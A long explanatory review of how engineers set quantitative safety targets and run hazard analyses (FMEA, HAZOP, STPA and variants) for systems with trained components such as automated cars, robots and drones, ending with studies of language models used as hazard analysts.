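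The other difficulty is that errors cluster from one image to the next. The formula still gives the correct average, but on the commuter route, the probability of missing the same pedestrian in two successive images is close to 0.05, whereas assuming independence would give 0.0025. Littlewood and Strigini defend the Bernoulli model for reactor protection systems partly because a year may pass between demands. Separate encounters with pedestrians are further apart in time than successive images, which is a good reason to state the final requirement per encounter. Pai accepts that camera images are not independent, but still assumes independence to derive requirements for an aircraft's sign detector, on condition that nobody relies on that assumption when testing the requirements.

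### Accidents in which nothing fails

A more radical objection is that even a valid failure probability for a component may be little help in judging whether the system is safe. Leveson points out in the *STPA Handbook* that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components, none of which has failed. For example, a hypothetical car's detector finds nearly every pedestrian but takes slightly longer in crowded scenes. The car's planning software ignores any report more than a fifth of a second old, because old positions are misleading. In a crowd, the detector's reports arrive too late to be used, so the car doesn't brake even though both components meet their specifications.

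*System safety engineering* (2014), an essay on Leveson's work, quotes her conclusion that safety is "a system property, not a component property". *System safety* (2018) explains that she wants engineers to spend less effort on preventing failures and more on controls that keep the system's behaviour within safe limits. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies this approach to AI. AUC is a common accuracy score for classifiers, and the title means that a system can score highly and still be dangerous.

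Slides from AVIATE (2024), a research group at the University of Illinois, go further and criticize probabilistic risk assessment in general. They list two evaluations, one from the 1980s and one from 2002, in which the results varied by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They also say that every accident the speaker had seen came with an assessment showing that it could not happen. This second point is weaker evidence, because someone who studies accidents rarely sees the assessments of systems that never had one. The spread in results is more worrying, but it mostly counts against combining long chains of estimates for a whole system. A miss rate that engineers have measured on a large sample is more reliable.

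Component probabilities are still useful, though the objection does show that they are not enough. A detector that misses half of all pedestrians is dangerous however well the rest of the car is designed. Engineers can also put the component's error rate into a model that includes the interactions. Werling and colleagues feed the measured uncertainties of BMW's sensors into simulations of the complete driving system and count how often the car violates its safety requirements. Such a simulation would reveal the late reports in the invented car, but only if it reproduced the delays instead of assuming instant delivery.

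Idaho National Laboratory (2024) combines the two schools more directly for the digital controls of nuclear plants. Its engineers use a system-theoretic analysis to identify what could go wrong, then estimate probabilities for the software failures. The analysis has to come first because nobody can assign a probability to an interaction they haven't thought of. The software estimates draw partly on methods for assessing human error, so they are less direct than a count of a detector's misses.

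### Rigour for bugs, probabilities for performance insufficiencies

Most engineers who have developed a method for trained components use both a level and a number, because a trained component can go wrong in two different ways. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) mentions a case of uncontrolled acceleration caused by a "not a number" error, the value a computer returns for an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero. That is a bug, which a rigorous development process should catch. The detector's trouble with low sun is a performance insufficiency. More training may reduce it, but some errors will remain, and the system's designers need to know how many.

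Pai's method uses the severity of the hazard to set both a development assurance level (DAL) and a numerical target for the trained component. The fault tree follows normal aviation practice in leaving out coding errors in conventional software, but departs from it by including wrong outputs from the trained component. Werling and colleagues make the same distinction for cars. They rely on the ISO 26262 process to deal with bugs, because engineers have no broadly accepted way to validate software reliability statistically, and they define measurable variables for the performance insufficiencies. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) also leaves some classes of failure to the existing standards and analyses the model's insufficiencies separately.

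Braband, of the train maker Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, also keep the normal safety assessment and give the model a share of the random-failure budget. IEC 61508 was an obstacle because it advises against using AI for fault correction from SIL 2 upwards. They interpret this as applying to AI that changes a control system in response to a fault, and not as ruling out AI in the system's ordinary function.

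Some errors could be classed as either bugs or insufficiencies, such as poor performance caused by a mistake in the training software that mislabels a tenth of the cyclists. A test of the finished component counts the missed cyclists either way, so the measured miss rate covers any bug common enough to show up in the sample. Process rigour has to deal with rarer bugs. Having both the software team and the perception team cover an error wastes some effort but is safer than each leaving it to the other. Werling and colleagues warn of such responsibility gaps where the car standards meet.

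There is also less evidence that a rigorous development process works for trained models than for ordinary software. Daniels and Tudor point to nearly 30 years of service experience with DO-178C and its predecessor. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is a loosely stated statistical argument, and that "we used accepted best practice" does not justify confidence in a highly critical system. No development process for trained models has a comparable record, so assurance has to depend more on the estimated failure probability.

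How far a failure probability can be relied on depends on how small it has to be. Littlewood and Strigini agree with Daniels and Tudor that nobody can show a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ before a system enters service. But the software in the main protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor only needed a failure rate below one in 1,000 demands, because it had a hard-wired secondary system as a backup, and statistical testing eventually demonstrated that rate with high confidence.

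## Setting the acceptable risk for the whole system

A component's maximum allowed failure probability depends first on the acceptable-risk target for the whole system. Engineers usually set that target in one of four ways. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) takes three of them from the rail standard EN 50126 and applies them to a car that drives itself on German motorways. The fourth, positive risk balance, comes from an ethics commission of the German transport ministry. The last column of the table gives all four in the same unit, using the paper's assumption that a user travels 4,000 km a year on motorways.

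| Principle | Rule | Origin | Limit for a motorway user, in deaths per billion km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | New risk < risk with human drivers | German ethics commission, 2017 | Below about 1.5 |
| GAMAB ("generally at least as good as") | New risk ≤ risk of the existing system | French railways | About 1.5 |
| MEM (minimum endogenous mortality) | Risk to one person ≤ 1/20 of the lowest death rate at any age | German railways | About 0.6 |
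| ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) | Below a ceiling, keep reducing the risk until further measures cost too much for what they achieve | British safety law | Ceiling of 25; no further effort needed below 0.025 |

The commission held that licensing an automated system is justifiable only if the system promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". This standard is easy to explain to the public, and regulators have adopted similar wording. The global rules that UN News (2026) reported in June require automated systems to drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

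GAMAB gives almost the same result as long as the existing system is a car with a human driver. It becomes stricter once automated cars are common, because each new model then has to be at least as safe as the last. Many AI functions have no technical predecessor, so Dong and colleagues propose a version that also allows comparison with human performance. An AI function on a driverless train, for instance, can be compared with a train driver.

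MEM can be applied without an existing system to compare against. It limits the risk of death that a technology adds for any individual to one twentieth of the lowest death rate of any age group. That rate is roughly 5 in 100,000 per year, at about the age of ten, so the limit is 2.5 in a million per year. The rule takes no account of the technology's benefits. The limit also tightens as children's health improves. It is now about a quarter of what it was with the death rates of the 1980s, so a machine that was acceptable then could be unacceptable now even if its risk hasn't changed.

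ALARP is the only one of the four that requires improvements to a system that has already met its limit, but EN 50126 gives no figures for it. Junietz and colleagues took their figures from a consulting firm, which set the upper limit near the risk of dying on the roads (10⁻⁴ per person per year) and the lower limit near the chance of a lightning strike (10⁻⁷).

Junietz and colleagues then argue for different limits for different people. Users choose the car and benefit from it, so they add the GAMAB and MEM limits together, which gives 2.15 deaths per billion km. That is about 40 percent more than in manual driving on the same roads, and so for users it fails the commission's test. For other road users, who get no direct benefit, they cap the new risk from each automated car at

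0.0625 / μ deaths per billion km

where μ is the share of cars that are automated. The limit is about 6 when one car in a hundred is automated, and 0.6 when one in ten is. It becomes stricter than the users' limit at about 1.6 million automated cars in Germany. The target for a single car therefore depends on how many the industry sells.

They would also give the technology time to improve, citing aviation as support. Each new generation of airliners began with a higher fatal accident rate than the aircraft already in service, but had the lowest rate within five to ten years. Under their formula for society as a whole, automated cars could be more dangerous than the trend in manual driving until they make up a quarter of traffic, and would have to be safer after that.

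### Which humans to compare with

The death rate for human driving varies by country and type of road. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in Britain, or about 8.4 and 3.2 deaths per billion km. The rate for German motorway users is 1.5 per billion km.

Much of the variation comes from the type of road. Koopman and Widen found that in Pennsylvania the death rate on the most dangerous type of road was about five times the rate on the safest. Suppose human drivers cause 2 deaths per billion km on motorways and 10 on country roads, and drive equally far on both, for an average of 6. An automated car that works only on motorways and causes 3 deaths per billion km has half the average death rate, but a rate 50 percent higher than that of the human drivers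 it replaces. Manufacturers tend to start with the easiest roads, so comparing their cars with a national average makes the cars look safer than they are. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) found that UN Regulation 157 and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 both use human driving as the baseline, but that only the EU regulation ties the criteria to the operating domain.

The baseline also depends on which drivers are counted. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) mentions a comparison with unimpaired drivers only, and even a goal of no accidents for which the car is to blame. If drunk drivers covered 2 percent of the distance and caused 30 percent of the deaths (again invented figures), leaving them out would lower the baseline by 29 percent. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving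 systems* (2026), the January draft of the UN rules referred to a "competent and careful human driver". That excludes drunk drivers and presumably many sober ones, but accident statistics don't identify careful drivers, so someone has to estimate their accident rate.

A new automated car has modern emergency braking, while the average human in the statistics drives a car about 12 years old. Koopman and Widen describe a possible "risk subsidy", in which better brakes hide the harm done by a worse driver. They cite an analysis by Goodall in which early users of one driver-assistance feature had an estimated 11 percent more crashes with it on than with it off, although the cars still did much better than the national fleet. A fair test would compare the automated car with a human driving the same model.

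### What a positive balance can hide

Suppose, again with invented figures, that human drivers kill 6 car occupants and 2 pedestrians per billion km, while automated cars kill 2 occupants and 3 pedestrians. Total deaths fall from 8 to 5, so the risk balance is positive, but pedestrian deaths rise by 50 percent. Koopman and Widen quote Goodall's judgement that automated cars may not be acceptable if they save 1,000 occupants but kill 100 more pedestrians. They also cite a European Commission ethics report, which recommends that no category of road user should face a higher risk, even if the total risk falls.

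They also raise a practical objection. Deaths are so rare that a new fleet would need years to show a lower rate. When they wrote, robotaxi companies were claiming one to three million miles each, perhaps a hundredth of what a comparison of deaths would need. Larger fleets have less of this problem, but miles driven with an old software version are weaker evidence about a new one. One bad update could also cause a cluster of serious crashes across a whole fleet, which is unlikely with human drivers.

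Defenders of positive risk balance reply that waiting leads to avoidable deaths. Kalra and Groves argued in 2017 for deploying automated cars once they are even 10 percent safer than human drivers. Defenders also argue that companies can estimate the rate of fatal crashes from minor ones, which are much more frequent. Koopman and Widen accept that this gives earlier evidence but doubt that it predicts deaths accurately, and a faulty update of the kind they describe would make the estimate unreliable.

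A better reply is that nobody has to use the principle alone. The ethics commission combined it with other rules, including one against choosing victims by their personal characteristics. Koopman and Widen's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) criticizes the industry for usually singling out the risk balance, and names Waymo and Cruise as companies that made it their main public message. Waymo's internal test is broader. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, by Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, sets out criteria for judging the remaining risk of each new deployment. Koopman and Widen also call a positive balance necessary but insufficient, so the dispute is mainly about what to add to it.

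A small improvement may not satisfy the public. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that people would tolerate automated cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance required a hundredfold improvement. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) points to one reason: most people rate their own driving as above average, so a car that is merely safer than the average driver does not impress them.

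### The quantitative risk norm

One way to stop a single average from hiding so much is to set several limits. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, propose a separate limit for each severity of harm. The group came from Volvo Technology, the Swedish research institute RISE and two automated-driving companies. They wanted to replace the hazard assessment in ISO 26262, in which engineers rate each hazard in each driving situation, and gave four reasons why it does not suit automated driving:

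1. The number of situations is practically infinite, so nobody can show that the list is complete.
2. ISO 26262 treats exposure as a given, but an automated car's own decisions affect which situations it meets. A car that slows down near parked vans will have fewer emergencies.
3. A fault is not dangerous in itself if the car can adapt to it. Brakes that manage only 4 m/s² are a hazard for a human who expects more, whereas an automated car that knows about the weakness can leave a longer gap.
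4. The assessment uses one frequency for conditions such as snow or pedestrians in the road, although these vary with the place and the season.

Under the risk norm, engineers first define consequence classes, such as light injury, severe injury and death, and set a maximum frequency for each. Warg and colleagues also include classes for events without injury, such as frightening a pedestrian by passing too close. Engineers then sort every possible incident into types and give each type a permitted frequency. For every consequence class j, the contributions of all incident types k must stay below the limit:

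Σ f(j, k) < limit(j)

Each incident type becomes one safety requirement, such as a maximum frequency for collisions with pedestrians at under 10 km/h. Nobody has to rate the car's behaviour in snow or beside a school, because accidents there count towards the same limits as accidents anywhere else. Designers can meet the limits with better sensors, lower speeds or a smaller operating domain.

Here is a norm with three classes and invented figures. It assumes that each accident injures one person, and gives frequencies per 100 million hours of driving.

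| Incident type | Permitted accidents | Light injuries | Severe injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a pedestrian at under 10 km/h | 400 | 360 | 40 | 0 |
| Hits a pedestrian at 10 km/h or more | 60 | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| Any other accident | 300 | 270 | 27 | 3 |
| **Total** | 760 | 654 | 97 | 9 |
| **Limit** | – | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

The design meets all three limits. If simulations then show 80 of the faster pedestrian collisions instead of 60, severe injuries rise to 107 and deaths to 11, and the design fails. The engineers could reduce those collisions, or they could halve the other accidents to 150, which would lower severe injuries to 93.5 and deaths to 9.5. The design would then pass again, but pedestrian deaths would have risen from 6 to 8 while other deaths fell from 3 to 1.5.

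A limit for each severity class therefore does not prevent risk from shifting onto pedestrians. Warg and colleagues warn that a low total number of deaths would hardly be acceptable if all the victims were children because children were harder to avoid. The simplest fix is to set separate limits for pedestrians in each severity class.

Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, wrote a norm for pedestrians alone, based on Swedish injury data. It allows one impact at under 10 km/h per 100,000 hours and one at over 40 km/h per billion hours. Dividing the average time between encounters by the permitted time between impacts gives the permitted probability of an impact per encounter. Krook and colleagues assume that a pedestrian appears in the road once per 1,000 hours on a 50 km/h city street and once per 10 million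 hours on a 100 km/h motorway. The norm therefore permits an impact at over 40 km/h in one encounter in a million on the street and one in a hundred on the motorway.

Restricting a car to motorways thus makes the requirement per encounter looser, because encounters are rare, but it also makes a fair human baseline stricter, because people drive more safely there too. An engineer who accounts for only the first effect will set a target that is too lenient.

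Warg and colleagues deliberately leave open what the norm's limits should be, so engineers still need one of the four principles to set them. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren note in *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* that a category for "other" losses can capture whatever the norm's list omits. That makes the norm's claim to completeness true by definition, but someone still has to estimate how often the unlisted accidents will happen. This means imagining situations when showing that the car meets the requirements, instead of when setting them.

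Warg and colleagues propose a single risk budget that covers bugs, hardware failures and performance insufficiencies. This avoids a weakness of ISO 26262, under which thousands of software elements can each inherit the same ASIL without anyone adding up their contributions. However, it requires a failure rate for bugs, which many engineers do not believe they can estimate. Werling and colleagues also start from a target for the whole car, in their case BMW's, but they reserve a fraction of it for each hazard.

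More recent work uses such limits while the car is driving. In *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems*, Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues (2026) simulated a car that might hit a jaywalking pedestrian if it brakes too little, or be hit from behind if it brakes hard. Limits for several levels of injury made the simulated driving safer. The simulation covered only these two kinds of collision, and the earlier paper lists covering every accident a car can have as an open problem.

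### Combining a limit with a duty to improve

*Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that several acceptance criteria may apply to one system, sometimes in different units, such as deaths per year and severe accidents per year. In *An Assurance Case Pattern to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets for AI Components*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues propose combining two criteria for trained components. Developers would have to show that the component meets a numerical target derived from MEM, GAMAB or positive risk balance, and that they have made the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

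One example is a component that reads stop signs on public streets in Germany. It fails if it gives information that could send the car across a junction without stopping, and gives no warning. The probability of failure must be below 0.002, with a statistical confidence of 0.9999. If the best available model fails at one sign in 200, a probability of 0.005, the component is not safe enough to use, even if its developers have done everything practicable. A later model that fails at one sign in 1,000 meets the target, but if a cheap change to the training data would halve that rate, the developers still have to make the change.

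Combining a fixed target with an effort requirement suits a technology that improves quickly, because a fixed target soon becomes easy to meet and an effort requirement alone would approve an unsafe system if the alternatives were worse. The effort requirement is harder to check, however. Engineers have little evidence of how much a given measure improves a trained model's safety, so they cannot easily say when further effort stops being worthwhile. The 0.002 figure is also an example. Kläs and colleagues require the component's target to take account of the system's, but leave developers to derive it.

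## Finding the hazards a trained component can cause

Engineers can divide an acceptable-risk target only among identified hazards. Three common procedures for finding hazards are failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), HAZOP and STPA. An invented example shows how they differ.

A robot arm moves metal parts from a conveyor to a bench, and people sometimes walk up to it. An overhead camera films the floor, and ten times a second a trained detector reports the position of every person it finds. The controller, which is ordinary software, stops the arm when a report places someone within two metres of it, and lets it resume after a full second without such a report. The hazard is that the arm moves at working speed while a person is within its reach.

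### Three procedures on one robot

In an FMEA, engineers list each part, the ways it can fail and the effect on the system. The arm's brake can fail to hold. The camera can lose power, slip on its mount, or freeze and keep sending the same picture. Finding this last failure is valuable because a detector that keeps receiving a picture of an empty floor will keep reporting an empty floor. The remedy is for the controller to check that every picture has a new time stamp.

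For the detector, the engineers would write "misses a person" as the failure. They know the effect, but the cause is hard to fill in because nothing has broken. Many teams also rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three ratings to decide what to fix first. A crushed hand rated 10, 2 and 3 and a bruise rated 3, 4 and 5 both score 60, so the score is a poor guide to which problem matters more.

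HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical industry. A team takes each flow of material or information and applies a set of guide words to it. These are some results for the detector's reports to the controller:

| Guide word | What could happen | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | A worker stands by the arm and the detector reports nobody | The arm keeps moving |
| Late | The report arrives half a second after the picture | Someone walking towards the arm is about 0.8 metres closer than the report indicates |
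| Part of | Two workers are present and the detector reports only the one farther away | The arm keeps moving near the other |
| As well as | The detector reports a worker's reflection in a steel cabinet | The arm stops needlessly, and staff may start switching the system off |
| Other than | The detector takes a worker with a trolley for a trolley | The controller ignores the report |

An engineer working through a list of broken parts could easily overlook a late or incomplete report. But HAZOP can miss hazards too. Qi, Conmy and colleagues, in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describe its basic assumption that a problem can arise only when something deviates from the design intent.

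STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) is the technique Leveson developed with accidents in mind in which no component fails. Engineers name the losses and hazards, then draw a diagram of the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive. Next, they check each command for four ways in which it could be unsafe:

| | "Stop" | "Resume" |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | A person is within two metres and the arm keeps moving | No danger, only lost time |
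| Present | The arm halts with a heavy part hanging over someone | A person is still within reach |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The arm stops after hitting the person | The person is still walking away |
| Too short or too long | The arm starts again while the person is still there | Does not apply to a single command |

In the last step, the engineers look for reasons why each unsafe command might occur. The controller might send "resume" while a person is within reach because the detector missed the person, which is the failure already listed in the FMEA. It might also send the command when the detector is working correctly. If a worker kneels behind the bench to pick up a dropped part, the camera can't see the worker, so the detector correctly reports that nobody is visible. After one second, the controller starts the arm, as its designers intended. The engineers could prevent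 this without building a detector that finds people behind benches, by requiring the worker to press a restart button outside the arm's reach.

An experienced team might think of the kneeling worker with any of the three procedures, but only STPA has steps that lead engineers to it. STPA does not seem to cover every cause that engineers find with the older techniques, although *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) reports a common view that it covers them all and more. An engineer using STPA will find the frozen picture only if they ask how the feedback could be wrong and happen to think of it, whereas an FMEA has a separate entry for the camera. Qi and colleagues also consider HAZOP easier to carry out and explain.

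Few studies compare FMEA and STPA directly. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) compares them on text-to-image models and finds STPA more structured and better at revealing hazards that come from how a company develops a model and builds it into a product. But these models don't control machinery, so the result is weak evidence about robots.

Engineers can use all three procedures to establish that failing to detect a person is dangerous, but they will not discover from them that this particular detector does badly on people in orange overalls standing in front of an orange arm.

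### HILLS: guide words for the making of a model

In 2022, Qi and colleagues presented HILLS, a version of HAZOP meant to find causes of hazards inside the trained component. Their example is an autonomous underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an image-recognition model to find a dock and steer into it. They divide the analysis into three levels.

At the system level, engineers apply guide words to the hardware, the software and the data flows, much as in ordinary HAZOP. For instance, "no action" means that the vehicle drifts erratically with the current. One possible cause is that the camera has stopped sending data, and one remedy is a second, acoustic guidance system. A crash into an obstacle can have several causes, including "misclassification". To analyze misclassification further, engineers have to examine how the developers made the model.

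The lifecycle level covers development steps, such as collecting data, labelling it and choosing the training settings. Some guide words get new meanings here. "Less", which meant too little of an additive in a chemical plant, now means too little data. Qi and colleagues also add five guide words: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data that nobody can label) and "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered). Applying "wrong" to labelling identifies the hazard "low prediction accuracy", which they call latent because it can do harm only through the rest of the vehicle.

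At the innermost level, engineers examine the blocks of the neural network. If the network extracts image features imprecisely, it may have too few layers, in which case the remedy is to add more.

The analysis gives engineers many more causes, but the causes are broad. Bad labels, too few layers and unsuitable settings all lead to "low prediction accuracy" or "wrong outputs". Engineers still don't know which objects the vehicle would misread, in what conditions or how often, so they can't turn the entry into a requirement or a test. One listed remedy is to keep the classifier's reliability for critical objects above "X", but Qi and colleagues don't give a value for X, which a safety engineer needs.

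Qi and colleagues propose two ways to connect the levels. In the first, engineers look for the same guide word on two levels and check whether one problem causes the other. For example, "no localisation" during development might explain "no action" at sea. They acknowledge that the choice of guide words is subjective, so this method works only if the experts choose the same words. The second is a Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes to effects with conditional probabilities. The probabilities in their sample network are made up, and experts would have to supply real ones. They call the practical use of such networks an open challenge.

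### RL-STPA: searching by experiment

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) look for hazards by experiment instead. They study reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. The trained model turns sensor readings directly into actions, so engineers have no separate planner or braking logic to draw in an STPA diagram. RL-STPA replaces the diagram with the phases of a mission, which engineers can test one at a time.

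Senczyszyn and colleagues use the example of a simulated drone that delivers parcels in a forest and must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. They divide its flight into takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. For obstacle avoidance, they identify four unsafe actions: the drone does not avoid an obstacle, avoids one that isn't there, reacts too late, or swerves too weakly. They then place the drone in front of a tree, with its target on the far side, and vary the wind.

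| Wind speed | Flights that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

In still air with a cluster of three trees, 90 percent of the flights succeeded. The flight paths showed that the drone usually failed because it swerved by the wrong amount. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to use in winds of up to 4.5 m/s, with obstacles like those in its training. They then added training stages in stronger wind, and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but left the results to a later paper.

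"Wind above 4.5 m/s" is a more useful statement of a cause than "misclassification" or "unfamiliar conditions", because an operator can measure the wind before takeoff and an engineer can reproduce it in a test. A team could look for similarly specific causes for the robot's camera by varying the light, the workers' clothing and how much of a person the bench hides.

But the evidence for the drone's limit is thin. Senczyszyn and colleagues plot 20 flights for each condition they illustrate, so 95 percent probably means that one flight in 20 failed at a wind speed they declare safe. Even in still air, the drone came within 0.25 metres of the tree, which avoided a collision but broke the first safety constraint on their list.

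Their method also depends on someone choosing the right conditions to vary. Six conditions with ten settings each give a million combinations. Senczyszyn and colleagues say they cannot guarantee finding every route to an accident and may miss rare cases. They add that experts have to divide up the mission by hand, that the tests reveal correlations and not causes, and that a real drone may fail in ways the simulator can't reproduce.

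### When is the list complete?

No procedure includes a reliable way to tell when analysts have found every hazard. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that nobody can verify before deployment that an analysis covers every failure that could cause harm. Incidents reveal new kinds of failure, often years after the design decisions, and companies tend to keep their incident records private. Qi and colleagues suggest that engineers can skip the innermost level of HILLS once they have found and dealt with all the hazards at the other levels, but a team can't apply this rule if it can't tell whether it has found them all.

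STPA lets engineers confirm that they have considered all four types of unsafe action for every command in the diagram, but they can still miss hazards that involve something the diagram leaves out. Suppose a maintenance technician can change the robot's stopping distance from two metres to one. If the diagram leaves out the technician, the engineers can check every command in it and still miss this hazard.

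The diagram also varies from one analyst to another. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that this strongly affects the outcome and offers a sequence of steps for drawing the diagram more consistently, but it does not test whether several analysts would then agree. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) applies guide words to diagrams of how people and robots interact, which closely matches the camera example. In three robot projects with 91 to 122 messages in their diagrams, a single analyst could do most of the analysis and have experts check it. But each project had only one analyst, so this paper does not test agreement between analysts either.

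Medicine provides a better test of agreement. Two teams in the same British hospital trust separately carried out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics. Each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* reports that both teams left out missed doses, the failure staff reported most often in the trust's incident database. The teams' scores for severity and probability also did not correlate significantly with that database.

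The overlap gives a rough idea of how much was missing. If the two lists were independent random samples from one pool of failures, the pool would contain about

50 × 50 / 17 ≈ 147 failures

Together the teams named 83, which leaves 64 that neither found. The true number could be higher, because obvious failures that every team lists inflate the overlap. It could also be lower, if the teams described the same failure in different words. Engineers can't use this estimate to prove that their list is complete, but they should keep looking if two teams' lists for the robot barely overlap.

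STPA does not remove the problem, since analysts who used it on two occasions showed only weak to moderate agreement with their own earlier results. Combining several people's work seems to help. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* compared analyses made with another systems-based method against an expert's analysis. Individuals' results matched it poorly, but their pooled results matched it significantly better. The expert's analysis may also have gaps, so a close match does not prove that the pooled list was complete.

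### Language models as analysts

Thorough analysis takes a lot of work. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that a small system with five components and 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 accident scenarios. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which argues for using STPA on general-purpose AI models, describes a Google pilot that took two engineers five months of part-time work. This workload is a strong incentive to give the job to a language model.

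A language model can easily produce a long list of hazards. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used one to analyse an app that recommends walking trails. It generated 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars, and they merged these into 50. One was useful: the app might recommend a trail during hazardous conditions. Another, that the system lacked a central dashboard, is more a missing feature than a hazard. Hong and colleagues offer the example to illustrate a workflow, not to measure what the model missed.

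Raeisdanaei and colleagues checked the quality of the model's output on an aircraft wheel-brake example from the STPA handbook. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of 50 generated unsafe actions and 49 of 50 accident scenarios as both correct and useful. These figures probably overstate the model's ability. The handbook is public, so the example may have been in the model's training data. In addition, 22 of the scenarios concerned hazards from other systems that the prompt had included, and the raters marked all 22 as correct and useful. One described a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting scientific data, which seems of little use to a brake designer.

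Earlier tests were less favourable. Siddique cites a test by Diemert and Weber in which 64 percent of a language model's responses contained useful information, and another by Charalampidou and colleagues in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions. When researchers tried four models on HAZOP, only 19 to 37 percent of the scenarios the models generated were valid.

A tool can make a model look for unsafe actions systematically. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built one that creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or explain why the combination does not apply. With models from five vendors, the tool listed 45 to 183 unsafe actions per system. However, the model also writes the description of the controllers, so it can fill every slot and still miss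 a controller, such as a maintenance technician, that it left out of the description.

Tetteh and colleagues also found that measured agreement depends heavily on how entries are compared. The first version of their measure compared entries by identifier, so it showed total disagreement between models that had only given the same controllers different names. Later, comparing entries by meaning instead of by shared words raised measured agreement by 43 to 61 percentage points.

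The most demanding test, in *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses 3,000 hazard assessments that certified safety engineers made for real car projects under ISO 26262. All concern the same malfunction, in which the car produces unrequested drive force or torque. The cases differ in details such as the road, the weather, the speeds and the other people nearby.

Wu and colleagues gave nine language models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, two tasks. The first was to describe the dangerous event, its physical consequence and the people at risk. The second was to rate severity, exposure and controllability, which determine the ASIL under ISO 26262. A separate language model marked the written answers against the engineers' versions, and its marks agreed closely with human experts' marks on a sample of 180.

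With three worked examples in the prompt, every model scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. For the chain of events leading to the accident, the best score was 0.20, or about 1.8 on the original scale of 1 to 5. This seems inconsistent with Wu and colleagues' conclusion that models generally describe hazardous events well. They explain that models tend to leave out context such as a slope, a slippery surface or the distance to the next car. In one example, the engineers' version has the car going downhill towards a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model describes a straight road and gives no distance. But the printed scenario doesn't mention a slope, so the models may have lost some marks for omitting details they weren't given.

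The models did badly at grading risk. Wu and colleagues use macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare grades as much weight as common ones. These are the best results, next to those of a simple program with a few fixed rules, such as giving the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved:

| Rating | Best language model | Fixed rules | Model set-ups that the rules beat, out of 18 |
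|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0 |
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 |
| ASIL | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 |

Much of the disagreement was over controllability. In one case, a car is slowing down at 40 km/h while a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead, which leaves the driver about three seconds. The engineers judged this easy to control and arrived at ASIL B. The model gave the same severity and exposure ratings but the worst controllability rating, which raised the grade to ASIL D.

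That error would cost money, but grading a hazard too low can lead to deaths. The models graded 14.9 percent of the cases that needed an ASIL as QM. When Wu and colleagues told the models to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41.0 percent. For ASIL C, the strictest grade in the data, it rose from 10.8 to 39.2 percent. The same instruction increased the overall accuracy of several models, probably because QM is the most common grade and they chose it more often. A company that compared set-ups only on accuracy could therefore choose the more dangerous one.

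Disagreement among the engineers is unlikely to explain scores this low, since two reviewers agreed on about 90 percent of the annotations before a third settled the rest. But the reviewers had trained together and were checking existing assessments, which is much easier than finding hazards from scratch. The models didn't have to find the malfunction either, because the prompt named it. SAFARI therefore tests how well a model can assess a known, conventional fault, not whether it would identify the kneeling worker or any other hazard from a trained component. Newer models may also score higher.

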